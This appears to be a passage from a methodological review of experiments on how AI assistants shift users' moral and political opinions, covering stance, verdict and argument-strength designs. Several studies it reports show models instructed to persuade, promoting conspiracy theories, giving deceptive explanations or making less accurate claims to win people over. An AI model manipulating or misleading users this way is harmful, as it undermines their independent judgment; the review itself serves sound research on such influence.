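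Researchers can't measure a shift in opinion from logs, however, because the user doesn't rate her opinion before and after the conversation. She may have made up her mind about her boyfriend weeks earlier. Sharma and colleagues write of "potential" for this reason. They looked for signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had adopted judgments at odds with their own values, and found none. But they could see only single conversations, and a user who regrets accepting an assistant's judgment may never go back to say so. They also couldn't observe users' values directly.

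In a check against human labels, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" would count as agreement. False positives are a bigger problem when true cases are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is a true case and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the cases it reports are mistakes.

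Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. So a developer that tracked only approval ratings would see no problem with users handing over their moral judgments, and might even train its models to encourage this.

Logs are more useful when researchers also have ratings or decisions from the same people. Maier and colleagues coded whether each participant asked an open question ("what should I do?") or only asked for an opinion on a plan she already had, and they also had data on her final donation. Participants asked the AI for advice more explicitly than they asked other people, but their donations did not reflect this difference. A user can ask what to do without the answer changing her decision.

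## What happens when the assistant's stance is changed

When a user asks Claude whether she was in the wrong, researchers can't tell from the log what she would have thought if Claude had given the opposite answer. To find out, they have to change the answer. In the most useful experiments, they randomly assign each user to an assistant that takes a particular side, then compare the opinions that users of the different assistants end up with.

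### Four groups

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people and randomly assign them to four groups of 100. One group discusses the claim that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering with an assistant that favours it. A second group discusses the claim with the same assistant, now instructed to oppose it, and a third with a version that takes no side. The fourth group has a control conversation about travel, as in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment. Everyone then rates the claim from 0 to 100.

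Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Each should contain about the same share of vegetarians and of people whose ratings would have drifted toward the middle anyway. If users end higher with the assistant that favours the claim than with the one that opposes it, the difference comes from the assistant's stance or from chance. Suppose the results are these:

| Group | Average final rating | Difference from the control group |
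|---|---|---|
| Assistant favours the claim | 64 | +14 |
| Assistant opposes the claim | 52 | +2 |
| Control conversation | 50 | |

The stance effect is the difference between the two groups whose assistants took opposite sides:

stance effect = 64 − 52 = 12

The common movement is the average change that occurs whichever side the assistant takes, compared with the control group:

common movement = (64 + 52) / 2 − 50 = 8

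Of the 14 points that the "for" group gained, 8 are movement common to both groups and 6, half of the stance effect, depend on the side the assistant took. The "against" group gained 8 − 6 = 2 points. Someone who saw only the "for" group might credit the assistant's stance with all 14 points, and someone who saw only the "against" group might conclude that the assistant's arguments had backfired.

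The control group talked about travel, so the 8 points include the effect of just thinking about animals. The stance effect excludes this because both groups it compares thought about animals, and researchers can calculate it without a control group.

Splitting the 12-point stance effect evenly, 6 points up and 6 points down, assumes that the two assistants moved opinions equally far. The group whose assistant took no side tests this. If that group ends at 58, the assumption looks right. If it ends at 52, the assistant that opposed the claim had no effect, and the one that favoured it produced all 12 points.

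The groups also have to be large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated stance effect from two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. An effect of 12 points would be easy to distinguish from chance, but an effect of 4 would not. Researchers would need about 600 people in each group to detect a 4-point effect four times out of five.

### Early experiments

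Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which was set up to produce arguments that social media is either good or bad for society. Participants who saw suggestions leaned toward the suggested position, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Thinking about the subject can't explain the difference, because those who wrote unaided had done that too.

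In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants first discussed obscure political topics with it, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved further toward support than those who talked to the neutral one, and Democrats who talked to the liberal version moved the other way.

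On topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, an American law on trade in wildlife, the neutral version of the model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The liberal version did not move them significantly further (p = 0.98 for Democrats and 0.56 for Republicans), which Fisher and colleagues call a ceiling effect. The conservative version multiplied the odds of a more conservative change by about four compared with the neutral one. Everyone talked to some version of the model, so the study cannot show how far people would have moved without one. The change may well have come from learning what the Lacey Act does, which may have given people good reason to approve of it. About 81% of the opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants sought the model's opinion.

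In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. The model commented on their plans, and 48% of them asked for its opinion. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These shifts look more like advice-taking than the shifts on the Lacey Act did, though the budget was hypothetical.

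An assistant that takes no side does not necessarily push people in one direction. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI system to reflect on a policy question before discussing it in a group. About 30% of them changed their rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% and 17% in two comparison groups. But average opinion moved the same way in all three groups between the start of the experiment and the end of the discussion, and the paper treats this as a sign that the system did not steer people. This is reasonable evidence that the system did not push people in one direction, although the group discussion could have hidden a small effect.

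### Suggestions while people write

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another got suggestions from GPT-3.5 of about 24 words at a time, always in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

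People who got the suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the model's side than those who wrote unaided, on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words moved. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who got suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while those who wrote unaided did not.

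In both experiments the model took only one side on each topic. The results therefore correspond to the 14 points in the example, which combine common movement with half of the stance effect. The experiments don't show how people would have moved if the model had argued against testing. In Jakesch's earlier experiment, people followed suggestions on both sides, so common movement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

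The list of arguments gave people the same case without the writing help, and it moved them less than the suggestions did. If participants had only been weighing the arguments, one might expect the list to work about as well, though people may skim a list and read a sentence more closely when it appears in their own essay. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci offered several other explanations. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall during the survey. None of these is quite learning from reasons, and none is quite deference either, because the person need not see the model as an authority.

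Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in views.

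*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about warnings. Its participants talked for at least three exchanges with a model that was trying to change their minds, and a randomly selected group saw a general warning first. The two results may be compatible, because people can notice and discount an argument more easily in a conversation than while they are concentrating on writing an essay.

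### Assistants with moral principles

An essay on the death penalty doesn't show which moral principles the writer relies on. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to measure those principles. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

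Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act had large benefits, so a utilitarian would accept it and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten the benefits were smaller, and both would reject it. The method, called process dissociation, assumes that a person judges by consequences with some probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D. Two formulas then recover these probabilities from her answers:

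U = share of harms rejected when benefits are small − share rejected when benefits are large

D = share of harms rejected when benefits are large / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 8 of the 10 harms with small benefits and 5 of the 10 with large benefits has a U of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and a D of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. An assistant can raise one score without lowering the other, because the two are not opposite ends of one scale. If a person's answers are entirely utilitarian, U is 1 and the formula for D divides by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to drop five such people across their two studies.

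In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a version of the assistant, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. Lyu and colleagues report that right after the discussions, users of the deontological version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than users of the utilitarian version, who scored 0.98 higher on U. A gap of 0.90 puts the average member of one group above about 82% of the other.

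Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in D had shrunk by about two-fifths, though the paper's summary describes the change as "only slight decay". That is still a large effect two weeks after a single session, and few experiments on AI and opinion have measured effects after that long.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the assistant's arguments instead of complying superficially. The delay makes politeness an unlikely explanation. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that each participant had discussed with the assistant. Someone who remembered the assistant's answers, or their own, could score higher on D without having adopted any principle. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because participants could not have relied on remembered answers.

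The second study, with 274 participants, allows estimates of both quantities because it had a control group who judged the dilemmas without an assistant. On U, users of the utilitarian version scored 0.67 standard deviations above the control group, and those of the deontological version scored 0.75 below it. The stance effect is about 1.4 standard deviations, and the common movement is close to zero. On D, users of the deontological version scored 0.77 above the control group, and those of the utilitarian version scored 0.10 below it, which could easily be chance. The stance effect is about 0.9, and the common movement, by the formula, is about 0.3.

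But that 0.3 is not really common to both groups, because one of them hardly moved. It appears only because the formula assumes that the two versions have equally strong effects, when one had a much stronger effect than the other on this scale. Researchers should therefore report each group's difference from the control group alongside the two summary figures.

The participants also rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, such as legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological version made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by raising their D, and that the utilitarian version had no such effect. They had predicted this difference because a person who is anxious not to do wrong may prefer to leave existing policies alone.

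The estimates assume that the assistant raised D and that a higher D makes people reject policies, but the experiment established only the first. The second is inferred from which people rejected the policies, and people with a high D may differ in other ways, such as being more religious. Comparing the groups' policy ratings directly would avoid this problem but could miss small effects.

### Leaning, taking a side and persuading

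An assistant may lean one way even when nobody has asked it to. Shu, Karell and colleagues tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). Everyone read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The accounts, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

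Readers' average scores were 3.47 for Wikipedia, 3.57 for the default version, 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative one. The stance effect is 3.67 − 3.36 = 0.31 points, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The common movement relative to Wikipedia is about 0.05 points, or 1 point out of 100. The default group's average was about two-thirds of the way from the conservative group's to the liberal group's, so GPT-4o seemed to lean liberal even without instructions.

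The lean was slight, at 0.14 standard deviations. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default version when they analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. The overall effect is probably real, but it is close to the smallest an experiment of this size can detect. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the study, Karell calls the effects modest and says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, since each participant read two summaries on one occasion.

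Wikipedia's account of a strike may itself be slanted. The experiment measures the difference between the effects of GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's, and that difference would be the same if GPT-4o were balanced and Wikipedia leaned to the right.

In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) assigned 1,000 people in the UK to discuss one of five topics, including the use of animals in scientific research, for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that was openly for or against. On a five-point scale, people moved an average of 0.183 points toward the assistant that was for and 0.215 toward the one that was against. This put the groups about 0.4 points apart, equivalent to 10 points out of 100. The two shifts were nearly equal and opposite, but the study had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell how much opinions would have moved anyway.

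People's opinions shifted more when the assistant disagreed with them, as expected, because they had further to move, and drift toward the middle probably added to the shift. Yet they trusted the assistant more, and rated it as more persuasive, when it agreed with them. Users asked which assistant had influenced them most would therefore tend to name the one that agreed with them, even though it had shifted their opinions less.

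Assistants instructed to persuade are a different case. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how far such assistants can move people's opinions, using 19,145 participants and two American policy questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers told models from four companies to persuade the participant, and measured opinion immediately afterwards.

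In the first study, the conversations raised support for the lower fees by 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and a campaign advert raised it by 13.5 points. Conversations against a higher minimum wage lowered support by about 14 points, and the researchers estimate that an advert would have lowered it by about 6.

These figures can only be compared roughly with the Yale results, because Chen and colleagues counted people who supported a policy and Shu and colleagues averaged scores. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure can't exceed 0.5, so a rise of 20 percentage points is at least 0.4 standard deviations, about three times the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries. Some of the difference must come from the newer models, the back-and-forth conversation and the choice of topics. Still, it would be a mistake to estimate the influence of everyday assistants from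 experiments in which the assistant's job was to persuade.

In Chen and colleagues' second study, the assistants always argued against the participant's existing view, so their stances were not random. Assistants arguing for a policy talked only to its opponents, and those arguing against it talked only to its supporters. Assistants arguing for a policy moved between 17% and 26% of people, depending on the model, while those arguing against moved between 8% and 12%. The researchers point out that this difference could come from either the models or the people. Opponents of these policies may be easier to move than supporters, or more of them may be near the middle.

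Separating the two explanations requires some participants to talk to an assistant that agrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) included such a group in an experiment with 83 people. When the chatbot always disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% when it always agreed and 31% when it was balanced. The sample is small, but the results are some evidence that many people change an opinion during a conversation even when nobody contradicts them.

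Chen and colleagues also told half of the assistants to persuade by giving information. If people had shifted their opinions mainly because of the facts they heard, this should have produced larger shifts. On tuition fees in the first study, opinions shifted by 19.6 percentage points with the information instruction and 21.0 with the plain one, and on the minimum wage the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. A language model rated the 4,790 conversations of the second study for ten persuasive techniques. Opinions shifted most where the assistant urged the user to do something, such as sign a petition, and the use of named sources and numbers made almost no difference. The petition suggestions may be a result of the shift instead of its cause, since an assistant is more likely to suggest a petition to a user who is already being persuaded.

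### What a stance effect leaves open

In the example, the users of the two assistants ended 12 points apart, but this gap could arise without any deference. Suppose a careful listener should move 2 points for each good argument about animals. The assistant that favours the claim gives four arguments for it and one against, so its users should move up 6 points. The assistant that opposes the claim does the reverse, so its users should move down 6 points. If every user weighs every argument perfectly, the groups end 12 points apart.

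The result would be the same if users had ignored the arguments and moved 6 points toward whatever the assistant seemed to think. The experiment shows that the assistant's side affected users' opinions, but finding out why requires holding the arguments fixed while changing the verdict. The figure still matters to people who judge influence by how it happens, because a one-sided case can steer users who reason well.

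Even if the stance effect is near zero, users might be deferring to what the two versions of the assistant have in common. For example, both might say that pigs are as clever as dogs, a factual claim that most users would accept on trust, and both might frame the question as one about how much pain each animal feels. A user who would otherwise have asked whether people owe more to their own species might then never consider it. Her rating would rise with either version, and the rise would appear as common movement.

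Common movement could also reflect learning. If users learned that pigs are clever, it is reassuring that they learned it from both sides. The same 8-point movement is consistent with either explanation, because both versions run on the same model, and changing its instructions leaves most of its knowledge and habits as they were. Shu and colleagues suggest something similar about their own results, where the conservative summaries may have had less effect because the instruction conflicted with GPT-4o's own leanings. Randomly assigning users to assistants from different developers, which researchers also do to study how varied people's views become, would change more of what the two versions share.

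### Practical limits

An experiment that compares two stances needs an assistant that keeps to whichever one it is assigned. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 supported its assigned side until a participant argued strongly for the other, and then its suggestions began to follow the participant's view. They solved this by inserting a hidden reminder before the participant's latest sentence. The GPT-4o debaters in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also made concessions to their opponents. If an assistant concedes more on one side than on the other, the measured stance effect will be too small, and the movement common to both stances will lean toward the side it defends more consistently.

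Researchers check whether an assistant takes its assigned side. Eder and colleagues simulated 50 conversations and had a language model guess which side the assistant was on, and it was right every time. Fisher and colleagues gave their versions of the assistant a political questionnaire. These checks show that an assistant takes its assigned side, but not that the model argues both sides equally well. On moral questions, it is hard to tell whether the "for" assistant is more persuasive because the model argues that side better or because that side has better arguments.

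Users can also misread the assistant's stance, as about one in ten did in Wu and colleagues' trials. If 10% of users think the assistant holds the opposite view and move toward that view, a stance effect of 12 shrinks to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6.

Researchers can distort their results by discarding conversations in which the assistant refuses to argue its assigned stance. Suppose the assistant refuses to argue against the claim with ten of its 100 users because they have described cruelty to animals in upsetting detail. These ten would probably rate the claim high, say 79 on average, and the other 90 might average 49, so the whole group averages 52. If the researchers drop the ten conversations, the group's average falls to 49 and the stance effect seems to be 15 instead of 12. They can avoid this by counting every user in her assigned group, whatever the assistant did. Chen and colleagues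 hardly faced the problem, since in their second study they report only one conversation in which the assistant, Claude, declined to persuade and set out both sides.

Courtesy may inflate the stance effect, since users may report more agreement than they feel to avoid seeming stubborn. For this reason, Jakesch and colleagues left a gap between the writing task and the main question, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed in unrelated questions to disguise their purpose. A follow-up weeks later is a stronger safeguard, but researchers have a duty to debrief participants, so they must either delay the debriefing until then or measure opinions that it may have changed. Eder and colleagues, like Fisher and colleagues, told participants at the end that the assistant's opinion had been planted. Debriefing may not undo the influence, since telling people immediately afterwards made no difference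 in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment.

This also limits which questions researchers can use. Eder and colleagues chose low-stakes topics so that a planted opinion would do little lasting harm. Researchers could not responsibly assign people at random to an assistant that tells them to leave their partners, although logs of Claude conversations suggest that relationships are among the subjects on which people most readily let the assistant make moral judgments for them.

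Almost all of these conversations were short, one-time sessions. Eder's participants had at most five minutes, and Chen's typed about 68 words each. Lyu's had much longer sessions, with around 50 exchanges per person in the first study, and theirs is the only experiment here that measured opinions weeks later. Ordinary users choose their assistant, return to it for months and can ask it to argue the other side. Repeated use might strengthen or weaken its influence, and a user who catches it in a mistake may trust it less afterwards.

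## Whether reasons or the assistant's authority moved the user

### Holding the arguments fixed

An assistant that favours the claim about animal suffering and one that opposes it reach different conclusions and also choose different arguments. To separate the effect of the conclusion from that of the arguments, researchers can write a single set of arguments, say three for the claim and three against, and show it to all users. They then tell half of the users that the assistant agrees with the claim and the other half that it disagrees. The verdict effect is the difference made by the assistant's stated conclusion when the evidence and arguments are the same. If the first group ends at 57 on average and the second at 53, the verdict effect is 4 points.

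The stance effect in the earlier example was 12 points. If the two influences simply add up, the verdict accounts for 4 of those points, and the assistant's choice of arguments accounts for the other 8. Researchers can check whether the influences add up by varying them separately in four groups:

| | Assistant agrees with the claim | Assistant disagrees with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Most arguments favour the claim | 64 | 60 |
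| Most arguments oppose the claim | 56 | 52 |

In this table, the verdict makes a 4-point difference whichever arguments people read, and the arguments make an 8-point difference whichever verdict they see. In real results, the verdict might matter a good deal when the arguments are evenly balanced and hardly at all when they favor one side. The 4-point figure would then overstate the verdict's effect in a one-sided conversation.

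The remainder of 8 points is also hard to measure, because it combines the errors of two estimates. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 100 people, the remainder's standard error is about 5 points, so the true figure could easily be close to zero. With 600 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

A verdict effect can be reasonable, since a reliable source's opinion is itself evidence. A user who learns that the assistant opposes the claim may also reread an objection she had skimmed and find it stronger than she thought. She would then be responding to reasons, but her change of mind would still count toward the verdict effect.

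An assistant's verdict could make a user less critical of the arguments that support it. Researchers can look for this by showing some users the verdict before the arguments and others after. If the verdict has more influence when it comes first, it is probably affecting how people read the arguments. Researchers can also test whether users trust the verdict sensibly by telling some that the assistant did well on questions with known answers and others that it did badly. If their trust is sensible, the second group will give the verdict less weight.

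Neither a verdict effect of zero nor a stance effect of zero would rule out deference, because both groups may accept the same factual claims on the assistant's word.

### Strong arguments and weak ones

Persuasion researchers have an older way to test whether people assess arguments. They give some people strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion. The strong arguments should be much more convincing to people who think about them, but argument strength should make little difference to people who only notice who is speaking.

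The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, with Rachel Goldman, ran a well-known experiment in 1981. Students heard a proposal to make them pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. Some heard strong arguments based on data, and others heard weak ones based on anecdotes and personal opinion. The researchers told some students that the proposal came from a national commission on higher education and others that it came from a high-school class. They also told some that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it might start in ten years.

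Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those it would not affect responded mainly to the source. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that students with no stake in the proposal were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. They seemed to treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case was good.

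Researchers could do the same with an assistant. One version might argue that pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever the species, and the other that many famous people are vegetarians. If users end at 60 with the first and 48 with the second, they are probably responding to the reasons. If they end at 55 with both, something else is moving them. Deference could still contribute to a gap between the groups, because a silly argument might make the assistant look incompetent and so lead users to give its opinion less weight.

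*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used a related design with people. Participants judged news headlines or trivia statements with an AI that called each one true or false, with or without an explanation. False explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict alone. But false explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, which suggests that people paid some attention to the reasoning.

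*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison, testing how readily one language model adopts another's wrong answer. The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question, the correct answer presented as its own earlier choice, and a message from another model favouring a wrong answer. The message contained the wrong answer alone, an assertion that it was correct, reasoning irrelevant to the question, or a plausible but mistaken argument about the question. The table gives the percentage of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

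| Message from the other model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with irrelevant reasoning than when it was simply asserted, perhaps because the reasoning looked like an argument. DeepSeek's model adopted it less often with irrelevant reasoning, and for Qwen's model the irrelevant reasoning made little difference. All three adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific but wrong argument.

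These results are about models and don't show how people would respond. The percentages are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give in. The messages with more reasoning were also longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

The main experiment in the same paper shows why reasons don't guarantee a change for the better. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question, and when they disagreed, each reconsidered its answer. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer without seeing the others' answers. When the copies that had kept their answers saw only the others' answers, 29% of them switched to one of those. Of these 960 switches, 36% corrected a mistake and 31% replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

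Another 487 copies switched only after reading the others' reasoning. Of these switches, 30% corrected a wrong answer and 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These copies had already resisted the bare answers, so comparing them with the copies that switched on answers alone isn't quite fair. Still, switches that depended on reasons were no more likely to be improvements than switches that didn't. Hao and colleagues also gave the copies most likely to switch a prompt that encouraged independence. It reduced harmful and helpful switches alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

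### When the assistant is wrong

When a question has a known answer, researchers can compare how far users move toward the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong. If users move 20 points toward right answers and 5 toward wrong ones, they can tell the two apart to some extent. If they move 12 points toward both, they can't, and are following the assistant whether or not it is right.

Users who follow an assistant blindly can still end up closer to the truth. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, users who move 12 points toward its opinion whether it is right or wrong end up 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points closer on average. Users who move 20 points when it is right and 5 when it is wrong end up 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 points closer. If the assistant is right only half the time, the blind followers gain nothing on average, while the others still gain 7.5 points.

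People can also resist a wrong answer because they already know the right one, without judging the assistant's arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to limit this by asking about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

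The researchers measured confidence in log-odds, where 0 means 50%. On average, confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would go to about 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. So people could tell right answers from wrong ones to a degree, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose a lot.

Some of the difference arose because the model sometimes argued for the correct answer in conversation after getting the question wrong when the researchers asked. Participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations despite the model's original mistake. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the correct answer. In 40 others, participants caught the model in contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions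 would fail with a model whose wrong answers were consistent with one another.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their confidence in its answer rose less (by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the others), and they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the model's original answers, even though some of them used their own judgment well.

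The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and more pay. They read GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. After the research they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. If they are right, a user who checks an assistant's claims after reading its conclusion is not checking them independently.

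Another explanation is that the web pages themselves misled people who knew little about law or surgery. Ten people who did the same research without any AI answer were right 73% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who had seen one. Separating the two explanations would require studying a larger group without AI answers and recording how often they moved toward the same wrong answers.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave call the tendency to adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They tested 1,372 people on questions that tend to draw a quick wrong answer from most people. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Participants could consult an AI assistant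 that had hidden instructions, assigned at random, to answer correctly or incorrectly.

*The AI Mind Trick*, in Brian's Newsletter, reports that access to a correct AI raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 15. If people were right about half the time on their own, the correct AI removed half of their mistakes and the faulty one spoiled 30% of their right answers, so they distinguished good advice from bad only somewhat. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, says participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

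The 73.2% overstates the AI's influence, because the questions are designed to lead people to a particular wrong answer and some participants would have given it without the AI. The 15-point drop is a better measure because it compares participants with people who had no AI. Participants were also solving puzzles for a researcher, and they may take more care over a question that matters to them, as the students who expected to sit the exam did.

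### Persuading people for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments by Thomas Costello and his colleagues in 2024 provide evidence that an AI's reasons can change minds. In them, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, replying to that evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

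Follow-up experiments tested why the model had changed people's minds. It had far less effect when the researchers told it to persuade without facts and evidence. In another experiment, with 955 participants, they described the model to some people as an AI and to others as a human expert, and found no significant difference in its effect. Special trust in machines is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't rule out deference in general, because people may also defer to a human expert.

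In all of these experiments the assistant nearly always argued for the truth, so they show how far people move when the assistant is right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested persuasion in both directions by having 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version of the model without its usual safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants also rated the assistant more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

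The equal 12-point shifts don't mean that people ignored what the assistant told them. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it was much less able to promote conspiracies. So people seem to have responded to the evidence, but they couldn't tell real evidence from invented. A further conversation, in which the assistant corrected the false claims, reversed the new beliefs.

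People can reason well from false claims that they have taken on trust. An experiment that shows everyone the same arguments and varies only the assistant's final verdict would count all the opinion change caused by such claims as due to reasons.

### What moves people in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models that were trying to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

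Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or adapting messages to the person mattered less. The amount of information the models gave in the conversation best explained the differences, and the most persuasive instruction told them to focus on facts and evidence.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. GPT-4o's claims were accurate about 62% of the time when it was instructed to persuade with information, compared with about 78% under the other instructions. If people had been checking the claims, the extra errors should have made the model less persuasive. Most participants had no practical way to check a dozen statistics during a chat, so they may have taken them on trust, or treated the number of statistics as a sign of a good case,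 as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did.

In experiments on two American policies, Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling assistants to inform people. Americans have heard a lot about the minimum wage, and new facts may have more effect on less familiar issues. If so, information should have a fairly large effect on views about animals, since few people know much about how pigs live or what they can feel.

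An assistant can also move people without changing its facts or its conclusion. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three real drug companies, whose names were hidden, as long-term investments. The evidence supported more than one ranking. Participants discussed their choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then ranked the companies again.

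The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation and kept the AI's recommendation, evidence and order of arguments the same. One matched the AI's tone to the participant's personality. The other tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, such as job, age, income or a preference for investments that last. With tailored arguments, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and they moved closer to the AI's ranking. Matching the tone had no reliable effect, though 53% changed their ranking with it and 41% without it.

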